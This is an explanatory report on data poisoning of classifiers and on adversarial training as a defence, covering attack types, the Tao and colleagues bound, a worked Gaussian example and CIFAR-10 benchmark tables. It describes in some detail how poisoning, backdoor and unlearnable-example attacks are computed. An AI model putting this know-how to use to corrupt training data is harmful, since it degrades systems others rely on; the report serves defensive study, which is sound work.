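# Adversarial training as a defence against data poisoning in multiclass classifiers

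## What are data poisoning, adversarial training and feature-space perturbation?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email as spam or legitimate, or an image of a handwritten digit as one of ten numerals. In supervised learning, a training algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters until its predictions agree with most of the labels in a training set, which is a collection of examples with their correct labels. Users then apply the trained model to unlabelled inputs. In data poisoning, someone alters, relabels or adds training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Researchers designed adversarial training to defend against a different kind of attack, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and tampers with the inputs to a trained model. Several groups have since tried to use it against poisoning, and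 some of them perturb selected features instead of whole inputs. How well this works depends a good deal on the type of attack and the type of perturbation, and the literature does not use consistent names for either.

### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) distinguishes evasion from poisoning by which data the attacker can manipulate. An evader can manipulate only test data, while a poisoner can also manipulate training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes them by the stage at which the attack occurs in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. During training, an attacker might control some of the examples, their labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. After deployment, the attacker can only control test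 inputs or query the model. Data poisoning in the strict sense requires only control of training examples or labels.

PDFRate, an online service that checked PDF files for malware, let users confirm or dispute its verdicts, which gave outsiders some control over its training data. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, point out that a malicious user could degrade the detector over time by submitting wrong feedback. An evasion attacker would usually have to disguise each malicious file, whereas poisoning has a lasting effect because the retrained model makes errors on files that nobody has altered.

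Poisoning is the harder attack to compute. An evader can look at a fixed model and search for an input that fools it, but a poisoner has to anticipate what training will make of the poisoned points. Muñoz-González and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem nested in another:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat\theta) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

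Here $D_p$ is the set of poisoned points, $D_{\text{tr}}$ the rest of the training data, and $D_{\text{val}}$ a set of clean examples on which the attacker measures the damage. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse, and $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters that training produces from clean and poisoned data together. The learner's loss may also include a regularisation term. Solving this problem naively means retraining the model for every candidate poison. They introduced a shortcut that runs a limited number of training steps and traces them backwards, and used it to attack small spam filters, each trained on 100 emails. An attacker who controlled 15% of the training data pushed the error of two linear classifiers up to 30%, and that of a small neural network up to 25%. These are worst-case figures, since the attacker knew both the data and the algorithm.

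### Kinds of poisoning

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than a hundred papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning, which they call indiscriminate, lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. In their illustration, poisoned points shift the boundary between stop signs and speed-limit signs until the model mistakes stop signs for speed-limit signs. NIST observes that routine monitoring of a model's performance usually reveals this kind of damage, but only after money has been spent on training.

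Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen, unaltered test inputs. The model classifies all other inputs as before, so overall accuracy is a poor way to detect the attack.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and labels them with a class of the attacker's choice. The model learns to associate the trigger with that class, so at test time it assigns any input containing the trigger to that class and classifies other inputs normally. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

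Whatever their aim, poisoning attacks also differ in what the attacker changes in each example. A label-flipping attack alters only the labels. A clean-label attack changes the input slightly and leaves a label that still looks correct to a human. Many backdoors change both. Clean-label attacks fit cases where the attacker supplies examples and someone else labels them. NIST's example is malware collection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and anti-virus software then assigns the label. Targeted poisoning is almost trivial for an attacker who controls the labels, because a few mislabelled copies of the target are enough, so research on targeted attacks has concentrated on the clean-label setting. Flipping labels to reduce overall accuracy is less efficient and may require a large share of the data. *Adversarial Training For Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*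 (Melis, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) treats corrupted labels as a separate threat and presents a defence designed for it.

Two quantities describe how much an attacker can do. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set the attacker controls; Cinà and colleagues count up to 10% as small and up to 30% as medium. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any one example. The defender also has a perturbation budget, which may differ from the attacker's. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a paper on provable bounds for poisoning damage, distinguishes bounded attackers from unbounded ones, who can inject arbitrary points. Of the two limits, only the poisoning rate applies to an unbounded attacker.

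### Standard adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed an earlier idea of training on adversarial inputs into what is now its standard form. They state the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

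The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and $y$ is its correct label. The model has parameters $\theta$. The perturbation $\delta$ is what an evader adds to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the defender wants to withstand. Mądry and colleagues mostly let $\mathcal{S}$ contain every $\delta$ that changes each pixel by at most ε. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over examples from $\mathcal{D}$, the source of the data. The inner maximisation is an attack that finds the permitted change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it fits the model to the attacked inputs.

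Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function keeps this direction and discards the gradient's size, $\alpha$ is the step length, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. (The method is called descent because it descends on the negative loss, which raises the loss itself.) For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.10 and a step of 0.03, and brightening it keeps raising the loss, the first three steps give 0.53, 0.56 and 0.59. The fourth would give 0.62, which is outside the budget, so the projection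 returns the pixel to 0.60.

One step of adversarial training with PGD then runs as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of examples from the training set.
2. For each example, start at $x$ or at a random point near it and apply the PGD update several times, with the parameters $\theta$ held fixed.
3. Replace each $x$ with the perturbed version and keep the correct label $y$.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed batch and change $\theta$ so as to reduce it.

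The next batch meets a slightly different model, so the attack has to start afresh. This makes the method expensive.

To test whether PGD comes close enough to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they noted that isolated points with higher loss could exist. In 2025, NIST still listed adversarial training among three classes of defence that had proven resilient against evasion, and gave its drawbacks as lower accuracy on clean data and the computation needed for training.

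The formula assumes that the attacker acts after training. In practice the defender does not have $\mathcal{D}$ and averages over the training set instead. If that set contains poison, the average includes the poisoned inputs, with whatever labels the attacker gave them. Step 3 keeps "the correct label", but the algorithm has no way to check which labels are correct. NIST's remedies for availability poisoning are cleaning the data, voting among several models, trimming the loss and adding noise. Adversarial training is not on that list, and its use against poisoning needs a separate justification.

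Muñoz-González and colleagues call poisoned points "adversarial training examples", by analogy with the adversarial test examples used in evasion attacks. This term is unrelated to adversarial training as a defence.

### More than two classes

With two classes, a misclassified example can only be assigned to the other class. With three classes there are six possible misclassifications, and with ten there are ninety. Muñoz-González and colleagues extended poisoning to multiclass classifiers and introduced a distinction that two-class work had not needed. An error-generic attack aims to make the model misclassify examples into any wrong class, while an error-specific attack aims to make it assign them to a class the attacker has chosen.

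The table gives invented counts for a classifier tested on 100 examples from each of three classes, A, B and C. Each row shows how the classifier labelled the examples of one true class.

| Training data | True class | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Clean | B | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Clean | C | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Error-generic poison | A | 70 | 15 | 15 |
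| Error-generic poison | B | 15 | 70 | 15 |
| Error-generic poison | C | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| Error-specific poison, A to B | A | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| Error-specific poison, A to B | B | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Error-specific poison, A to B | C | 5 | 5 | 90 |

Both attacks reduce accuracy from 90% to 70%, so accuracy alone does not show how different their effects are. After the error-specific attack, the model correctly classifies only 30 of the 100 examples of A, but as many examples of B and C as before. The false discovery rate for B, which is the share of predictions of B that are wrong, rises from 10% to 44% (70 of 160 predictions). Averaged over the three classes, however, the false discovery rate is about 26%, which is lower than the 30% under the error-generic attack. An evaluation of a multiclass defence that reports only averages could therefore miss an error-specific attack almost entirely, or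 rank it as the milder one.

In the nested problem above, error-generic attackers maximise the loss on correctly labelled validation data, while error-specific attackers relabel those data with the mistakes they want the classifier to make and minimise the loss on them.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested error-generic and error-specific poisoning on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, against logistic regression (a linear classifier) trained on 1,000 images. Error-generic poison making up less than 6% of the data almost doubled the error. The damage spread over all ten digits but was slightly uneven, with 5 among the easier digits to poison. In the error-specific attack, they tried to make the classifier mistake 8s for 3s. With less than 4% poison, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, and most of the misclassified 8s were labelled as 3s. A convolutional network,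 then the usual kind of neural network for images, held up much better in a smaller trial with three digits and under 1% poison. The researchers presented this trial as a proof of concept and did not claim that deep networks are safe. Later attacks justified that caution, and NIST's 2025 taxonomy includes availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning of neural networks.

In this report, a targeted attack aims at a chosen test input, while an error-specific attack aims for a chosen wrong class. Making a classifier label every 8 as a 3 is error-specific but not targeted, whereas making it label one particular image of an 8 as any other digit is targeted but not error-specific. Biggio and Roli warn that some authors call an attack targeted when it specifies which wrong class to produce. NIST uses the word in that sense for evasion attacks, but for poisoning attacks it uses "targeted" to refer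 to the chosen test input.

Standard adversarial training ignores which class the attacker prefers. The usual classification loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so the inner maximisation pushes an example towards whichever mistake is easiest to produce. This does little harm against evasion, because a model with low loss under every permitted perturbation also resists those aimed at a particular class. The same reasoning does not apply to poisoning, in which the attacker moves the boundary between classes A and B during training.

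### Three meanings of feature-space perturbation

A feature can be a measured value given to the classifier as input, or a value the classifier computes internally. Papers on poisoning use "feature-space perturbation" for changes to either kind, including two quite different ways of changing measured features.

Standard adversarial training changes input features within a norm ball, which is the set of all points within distance ε of an example under some chosen measure of distance. With the measure that Mądry and colleagues favour, every pixel may change by up to ε at once. With ordinary straight-line distance, a large change to one pixel reduces how much the others can change. This approach works well for continuous values but poorly for yes-or-no features, such as those in the spam data of Muñoz-González and colleagues, which record whether a given word occurs in an email. Changing such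 a feature from 0 to 0.1 produces a value that no real email could have.

PGD also needs a gradient with respect to the input, which neural networks and logistic regression provide. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, such as petal length with 2.5 centimetres, and its output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. A random forest has the same problem because it combines the votes of many trees. One can still perturb the inputs to these models at random or search for harmful changes by other methods. In the doctoral thesis *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, Paracha (2025) gives this dependence on gradients as the reason adversarial training works less well for traditional classifiers.

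Perturbing input features according to their importance does not require a gradient. Feature importance is a score for how much a trained model relies on an input feature. For trees and forests, it takes little extra computation to add up how much each feature's thresholds helped to separate the classes. For other classifiers, one can shuffle a single feature's values and measure how far accuracy falls. A feature that a tree never uses has no influence on its output, so perturbing it is pointless. Paracha's feature-oriented adversarial training (FORT) adds training points shifted by a rule based on these scores. It can be applied to any classifier with computable importance scores, and the thesis covers forests, single trees, neural networks and Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. Unlike PGD, which looks for the change that raises the loss most, FORT is not tied to a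 worst case, because a feature can be important on average without being the one that would mislead the model about a particular example.

Perturbing internal features requires a model that has them, which in practice means a neural network. Cinà and colleagues describe such a model as a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns the input into a new list of numbers, followed by a classifier $f$, which assigns a class from that list. A defender can perturb $\phi(x)$, the values in a hidden layer, instead of the image $x$. Some attacks also use this feature space. In a feature-collision attack, the poisoned image looks like a normal member of its own class, but its internal features nearly match those of the test image that the attacker wants misclassified.

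Distances in the input and in a hidden layer can thus differ greatly, and a perturbation budget of 0.1 means something different in each. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, it is a change of a tenth of the full range. In a hidden layer, it may be negligible or enormous, depending on the scale of that layer's values after training.

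## Why would training on perturbed inputs protect against perturbed training data?

Suppose a poisoner changes every pixel of a training image by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary digital image, and leaves the label alone. The defender has only the altered image, but the original must lie within 8/255 of it. A model that correctly labels every image within that distance therefore labels the original correctly. Standard adversarial training aims to produce such models. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) formalises this observation as a theorem and tests the defence against six availability attacks.

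All six are clean-label attacks, which Tao and colleagues call delusive attacks. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) lists several other names for the same family, including availability attacks and unlearnable examples. The term "unlearnable examples" comes from a protective use, in which people perturb their photographs before posting them so that nobody can train a useful model on them. Papers with that aim often call the person who perturbs the data the defender, but this report calls that person the attacker, whatever the motive.

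### The distance between clean and poisoned data

To measure how far poisoning has moved a whole data set, as the theorem requires, Tao and colleagues use the ∞-Wasserstein distance. When two data sets are the same size, each way of matching clean examples one-to-one with poisoned examples has a longest distance between matched examples. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the smallest of these longest distances. For probability distributions, the matching is between portions of probability instead of single examples. Examples with different labels count as infinitely far apart.

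The ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ contains every distribution that an attacker can reach by moving each example by at most ε without changing any labels. The limit applies to each example, not to the average move. If an attacker moves one example in a hundred by a distance of 1, the average move is only 0.01, but the ∞-Wasserstein distance can be as large as 1. The attacker may leave some examples untouched, so the ball also includes partly poisoned data.

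### The theorem and its proof

The clean risk of a classifier $f$ is its average loss on unaltered data, which Tao and colleagues call natural risk. The adversarial risk is the average worst-case loss that standard adversarial training minimises:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f,\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

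Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $B(x,\epsilon)$ is the set of inputs within distance ε of $x$. Let $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ be any poisoned distribution in the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the original distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Theorem 1 states that, for every classifier $f$,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D})\;\le\;\max_{\mathcal{D}'\in B_{W_\infty}(\hat{\mathcal{D}},\epsilon)}\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D}')\;=\;\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}})$$

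The clean risk on the original data is at most the adversarial risk on the poisoned data. The proof has three steps.

1. Distance is symmetric. If the attacker can turn $\mathcal{D}$ into $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ by moving each example at most ε, then reversing those moves turns $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ back into $\mathcal{D}$. The original distribution therefore lies in the ball around the poisoned one.
2. The middle term is the highest clean risk over all distributions in that ball. Since $\mathcal{D}$ is one of them, its risk cannot exceed the maximum.
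3. The middle term equals the adversarial risk. Moving each poisoned example to its own worst point within ε produces a distribution in the ball, so the maximum is at least the adversarial risk. No other distribution in the ball can do more damage, because each example contributes at most the worst loss in its own neighbourhood.

Tao and colleagues take the equality in step 3 from earlier work on distributionally robust optimisation, which trains models for the worst distribution near the observed one.

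The defender does not know $\mathcal{D}$ and so cannot compute the clean risk on it, but can train the classifier to reduce the adversarial risk on $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$. If a classifier errs on 20% of the poisoned data under the worst permitted perturbations, its error on the original data is at most 20%.

The proof does not depend on the number of classes. It matches examples only within a class, so the same inequality holds for each class separately. For example, the clean risk on images of cats is at most the adversarial risk on poisoned images of cats. This per-class bound matters for the error-specific attacks described earlier, but training usually minimises the average risk over all classes, so the risk for one class may stay high while the average falls. Tao and colleagues list unequal accuracy between groups as a possible side effect of adversarial training.

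### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem applies only if the attacker leaves the labels unchanged. A flipped label puts the poisoned data at infinite distance from the original, so no perturbation budget covers it. Defences against label poisoning therefore need a different argument. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who inserts examples that have no clean counterpart nearby.

The defender's budget must be at least as large as the attacker's. With a smaller budget, the original examples may lie outside the neighbourhoods that the defender trains on, and the inequality can fail. A larger budget preserves the inequality but loosens the bound. If the budget is large enough to turn an image of a 3 into an image of an 8, no classifier can have a low adversarial risk, because the same input would need two labels.

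Both budgets must also use compatible measures of distance. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of availability attacks and defences, includes an attack that alters only one pixel in each image but can change that pixel by a large amount. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this attack reduced accuracy to 14.69% under ordinary training. Adversarial training that allowed every pixel to change by up to 8/255 raised accuracy only to 14.95%.

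The theorem bounds the clean risk of whatever classifier the defender obtains, but it does not guarantee that training will succeed, even when all the conditions hold. If the adversarial risk remains high, the clean risk may be high as well. PGD can underestimate the adversarial risk because it searches only part of each neighbourhood. The theorem also applies to whole distributions, whereas training uses a finite sample. Tao and colleagues note that certified training methods could replace PGD and that an analysis of generalisation is still missing.

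### A worked example with robust and non-robust features

Tao and colleagues explain the mechanism by dividing input features into two kinds. A robust feature still indicates the correct class after any permitted perturbation. A non-robust feature is useful on clean data, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class. Standard training uses both kinds, so a poisoner can manipulate the non-robust features.

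Their example has two classes, $y=-1$ and $y=+1$, and $d+1$ numerical features. On clean data, the robust feature has mean $y$, and each of the $d$ non-robust features has mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. Every feature has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\sigma = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $d = 10{,}000$, a single non-robust feature classifies correctly only 50.4% of the time, but all 10,000 together carry as much information as the robust feature.

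The attacker may change each feature by ε = 2η = 0.02. For examples of class $+1$, the mean of each non-robust feature is 0.01 on clean data. A reversing attack lowers it to −0.01, so the feature indicates the wrong class. A reinforcing attack raises it to 0.03, which makes the feature look more useful than it is. In class $-1$ the attacker makes the same changes with opposite signs.

The best classifier for such data computes a weighted sum of the features and predicts the class from its sign. Let $w$ be the weight on the robust feature and $v$ the weight on each non-robust one. On clean data, the sum multiplied by the correct label is normally distributed, so the clean accuracy is

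$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w+d\,\eta\,v}{\sigma\sqrt{w^2+d\,v^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Under ordinary training, the best weights equal the feature means in the training data. After the reinforcing attack, for example, $w=1$ and $v=0.03$. The numerator is then $1+10{,}000\times0.01\times0.03=4$, the denominator is $\sqrt{1+10{,}000\times0.0009}=\sqrt{10}$, and Φ(1.265) is about 90%.

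Robust training finds the weights that work best when an opponent can shift each feature by another 0.02. After the reversing attack, a non-robust feature has mean −0.01 in class $+1$. If its weight is negative, the opponent raises the mean to 0.01; if its weight is positive, the opponent lowers the mean to −0.03. The feature hurts the model in both cases, so the best weight is zero. After the reinforcing attack, the opponent can lower the mean only from 0.03 to 0.01, so the feature remains useful. The opponent can lower the robust feature's mean only from 1 to 0.98.

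The table applies the formulas in Tao and colleagues' model to these values.

| Training data and method | $w$ | $v$ | Value inside Φ | Clean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean, standard | 1 | 0.01 | 1.414 | 92.1% |
| Reversed, standard | 1 | −0.01 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Reinforced, standard | 1 | 0.03 | 1.265 | 89.7% |
| Reversed, robust | 1 | 0 | 1 | 84.1% |
| Reinforced, robust | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.414 | 92.1% |

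Robust training discards the features that one attack reverses, losing whatever real information they carried. For the features that the other attack reinforces, it removes the excess weight and almost exactly restores the original classifier. The bound is also tight here. After the reversing attack, the robust classifier has an adversarial risk of 16.4% on the poisoned data and a clean risk of 15.9%.

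Robust training also lowers accuracy when nobody has poisoned the data. An opponent with a budget of 0.02 can change the mean of a clean non-robust feature from 0.01 to −0.01, so robust training discards these features too. By the same calculation, accuracy is then 84.1%, eight points below the 92.1% from standard training.

A defender could also neutralise the reversing attack with half the attacker's budget. A shift of 0.01 brings the mean of a reversed feature to zero, so the feature adds only noise. The theorem's condition on the budget is therefore sufficient but not always necessary.

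The example has only two classes, uses linear classifiers, and assumes unlimited data. It also underestimates the damage from reinforcement. With σ = 1, the standard classifier never loses more than about 3.5 points to the reinforcing attack, however many non-robust features there are, while deep networks trained on reinforced images can lose more than 80 points.

Other work suggests that deep networks respond differently from this linear model. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that, like the reversing attack, plants features of one class in images labelled as another. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, from 94.45% to 11.21%, but reduced that of a small two-layer network only from 56.15% to 55.78%. The paper attributes the damage to a loss of mutual information between a network's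 internal features for clean images and those for poisoned images. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Across nine attacks and a random-noise baseline, larger losses of information generally accompanied larger losses of accuracy (rank correlation 0.78), though this correlation does not establish a cause.

Liu and colleagues propose instead that the perturbations make deep networks behave more like linear classifiers. Using only a linear classifier, they computed perturbations that reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 92.11% to 12.77%. Zhu and colleagues object that some effective poisons are hard to separate with a linear classifier, so a linear shortcut cannot be the whole explanation. The theorem requires only that the perturbations be small, so it does not depend on which account is right.

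### Tests against six attacks

Tao and colleagues tested the defence on image classifiers. Five of their six attacks are simple enough to describe in a sentence or two each, and they start from the following ideas:

- P1, a reversing attack, uses a network trained on clean data to perturb each image towards a fixed wrong class while keeping its correct label. If cat images receive faint dog features, a network trained on them learns to associate those features with cats.
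- P2, a reinforcing attack, perturbs each image so that the clean network finds its correct class easier to recognise.
- P3 and P4 are versions of P1 and P2 that add one shared pattern to all images of a class.
- P5 adds a random pattern to each class, without using a trained network.

The sixth attack, L2C, is an earlier method by other researchers that trains a separate network to generate the perturbations. It took about 7,400 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with under 40 minutes for P1 to P4 and six seconds for P5.

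In the most detailed comparison, Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacker and defender could each change every pixel by at most 8/255. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, in per cent. "Random noise" means training on images with random changes within the same limit. FAT is a variant of adversarial training that makes the examples harder as training proceeds.

| Training data | Standard training | Random noise | PGD adversarial training | FAT |
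|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 | 87.43 |
| L2C | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 | 85.51 |
| P1, reversing | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 | 86.05 |
| P2, reinforcing | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 | 88.98 |
| P3, reversing by class | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 | 84.39 |
| P4, reinforcing by class | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 | 84.22 |
| P5, random by class | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 | 87.78 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so four of the attacks left standard training within about six points of guessing, and P5 left it within a fraction of a point. PGD adversarial training restored accuracy to between 83% and 87%. It also lowered accuracy on clean data by more than nine points, and that loss, rather than the poison, explains most of its remaining shortfall on poisoned data. Random noise hardly helped, which suggests that searching for harmful perturbations matters more than simply adding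 perturbations.

Adversarial training gave slightly higher accuracy on P2 than on clean data. The Gaussian model predicts this gain, because reinforcement helps non-robust features survive robust training. But P3 produced a similar gain with PGD, and the model does not predict a gain for a reversing attack. Tao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

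Further tests gave the same general result. The perturbations computed with one network also harmed four other architectures, except that P5 had no effect on DenseNet-121. Adversarial training improved accuracy wherever the attacks worked. It also helped on SVHN, a ten-class collection of photographed house numbers, where adding clean examples improved both standard and adversarial training. The ImageNet test is weaker evidence for multiclass problems because it used only two classes, a bird and a jellyfish, with 2,600 training images and 100 test images.

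These results are all overall accuracies, so they do not show whether accuracy recovered equally across the ten CIFAR-10 classes or whether some pairs of classes remained unusually easy to confuse.

### Choosing the budget and the features to perturb

A defender rarely knows the attacker's budget. Tao and colleagues tested different defence budgets against CIFAR-10 poisons limited to a straight-line distance of 0.5 over the whole image. For all five attacks, the best defence budget was below the 0.5 that the theorem requires: about 0.4 for P3 and P4, about 0.25 for P1 and P2, and only about 0.1 for P5. A budget that was too small left much of the damage in place, while one that was too large reduced accuracy slightly. The best budget was probably below 0.5 because, as in the Gaussian example, a defender can often make a planted feature useless without undoing the whole perturbation, and a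 smaller budget sacrifices fewer genuine features.

Qin and colleagues tested the opposite mismatch by giving attackers more than their usual budget. Like P2, an error-minimising attack makes the training images too easy to fit. Doubling its budget from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the accuracy of adversarial training from 82.51% to 77.82%. The defender's default budget was 8/255, so the guarantee no longer applied, but the defence kept most of its benefit.

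The choice of features can matter as much as the budget. Tao and colleagues reused a two-class data set in which each image shows a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit is always 0 for cars and 1 for trucks, so a network can ignore the photograph. VGG-16, another convolutional network, did so under standard training. It reached 99.9% accuracy, which fell to 49.1% when the researchers randomised the digits.

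Other researchers had already tried adversarial training on these images without success, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tao and colleagues instead let the digit's pixels change completely and left the photograph unchanged. With randomised digits, VGG-16 reached 91.2%, and two other networks reached 88.6% and 90.8%. This worked because Tao and colleagues knew which pixels contained the misleading feature, which a defender facing an unknown poison would have to find out first.

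### Later comparisons

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer attacks and several defence budgets, using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. Every attack had a budget of 8/255 per pixel except the autoregressive attack, which generates its patterns from random noise by a fixed rule and conventionally limits the straight-line distance instead. The table omits attacks designed specifically to withstand adversarial training, which the next section covers. The column headings give the defender's budget, and the entries give accuracy on clean test images in per cent.

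| Training data | Standard | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| Error-minimising | 24.17 | 52.81 | 84.29 | 85.42 | 84.57 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 11.21 | 22.48 | 88.14 | 85.48 | 82.70 |
| Neural tangent (NTGA) | 23.11 | 87.87 | 88.36 | 86.27 | 84.22 |
| Autoregressive | 17.41 | 92.45 | 89.81 | 87.09 | 84.54 |
| Transferable (TUE) | 11.25 | 91.70 | 89.29 | 86.07 | 84.10 |
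| Game-theoretic (GUE) | 12.04 | 17.66 | 71.21 | 86.54 | 84.37 |
| Mutual-information (MI-UE) | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 |

For the six older attacks, the results agree closely with those from 2021. Adversarial training at 8/255 brings accuracy to within 2.4 points of what it achieves on clean data. A budget of 4/255 is better against four of the attacks, almost as good against the error-minimising attack, and clearly worse against GUE. A budget of 2/255 works very well against three attacks and poorly against the other three. A defender who does not know the attack therefore has reason to use 8/255 despite its drawbacks.

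Zhu and colleagues' MI-UE attack is the exception. It makes the internal features of images in the same class more alike and separates those of different classes. Zhu and colleagues compute the perturbations with a network trained in the ordinary way, so the attack does not depend on anticipating adversarial training, yet at 8/255 it leaves accuracy 14.5 points below the clean-data result. This does not contradict the theorem, because the clean risk can be high whenever the adversarial risk on the poisoned data is high, even when the budgets match.

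*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a similar result for an attack that aims to increase the lowest error any classifier could achieve. PGD adversarial training on the poisoned data reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the original examples. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy even without poisoning, so the poison probably accounts for only part of that gap.

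The 2023 results from Qin and colleagues are somewhat less favourable than those of Tao and Zhu. Across eight attacks other than the one-pixel attack, adversarial training gave between 69.70% and 82.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The lowest figure was for NTGA, against which Zhu and colleagues later obtained 84.22%. Qin's and Zhu's groups may have used different poisons or training settings, and their disagreement is a reason not to read much into small differences between benchmarks.

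Other defences also often recover more accuracy in both benchmarks. In Qin and colleagues' tests, strong JPEG compression of the training images beat adversarial training on six of nine attacks. UEraser-Max, which trains on whichever of several image transformations gives the highest loss, beat adversarial training on eight. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a specialised defence called D-VAE gave 84.86% accuracy against MI-UE, compared with 70.56% for adversarial training, and its accuracy on clean data was 93.29%. These methods do not have to keep their changes within a fixed distance of each image, so they can remove small patterns with less loss of accuracy.

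In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) describe adversarial training as partially effective and object that matching a stronger attacker reduces clean accuracy proportionally more. They train a program to choose image transformations, such as shearing and blurring, that raise a network's loss. With ResNet-18, their method reached 80.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images poisoned by the error-minimising attack. That is below the 84.57% that Zhu and colleagues obtained with adversarial training, although the two experiments used different set-ups.

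### How much of the data must be poisoned

In the experiments above, the attacker perturbs the whole training set. This is realistic for data protection, where an owner can alter every photograph before release, but most poisoners could alter only a far smaller share of the data. Liu and colleagues argue that attacks of this kind cannot greatly reduce accuracy when part of the data remains clean, and Qin and colleagues found that the effect mostly disappeared at small poisoning rates.

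*Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports the accuracy of standard supervised training on CIFAR-10 under three attacks. Accuracy ranged from 75.6% to 84.2% when the attacker poisoned 95% of the data, from 82.2% to 89.2% at 90%, and from 87.6% to 91.2% at 80%. So when one image in five was clean, standard training was more accurate than adversarial training at 8/255 is on entirely clean data, which is roughly 85%.

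The defence is thus most useful against an attacker who controls nearly all the data. In Tao and colleagues' results, PGD adversarial training lowers accuracy by 9.4 points if the data are clean and raises it by 67.1 points if L2C has poisoned all of them. If those were the only two possibilities, the defence would improve expected accuracy once the chance of poisoning exceeded about 12%. A defender who expects an attacker to control a fifth of the data or less has little reason, based on these figures, to accept the loss of accuracy for protection against this kind of availability poisoning.

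## Can an attacker who expects adversarial training still do damage?

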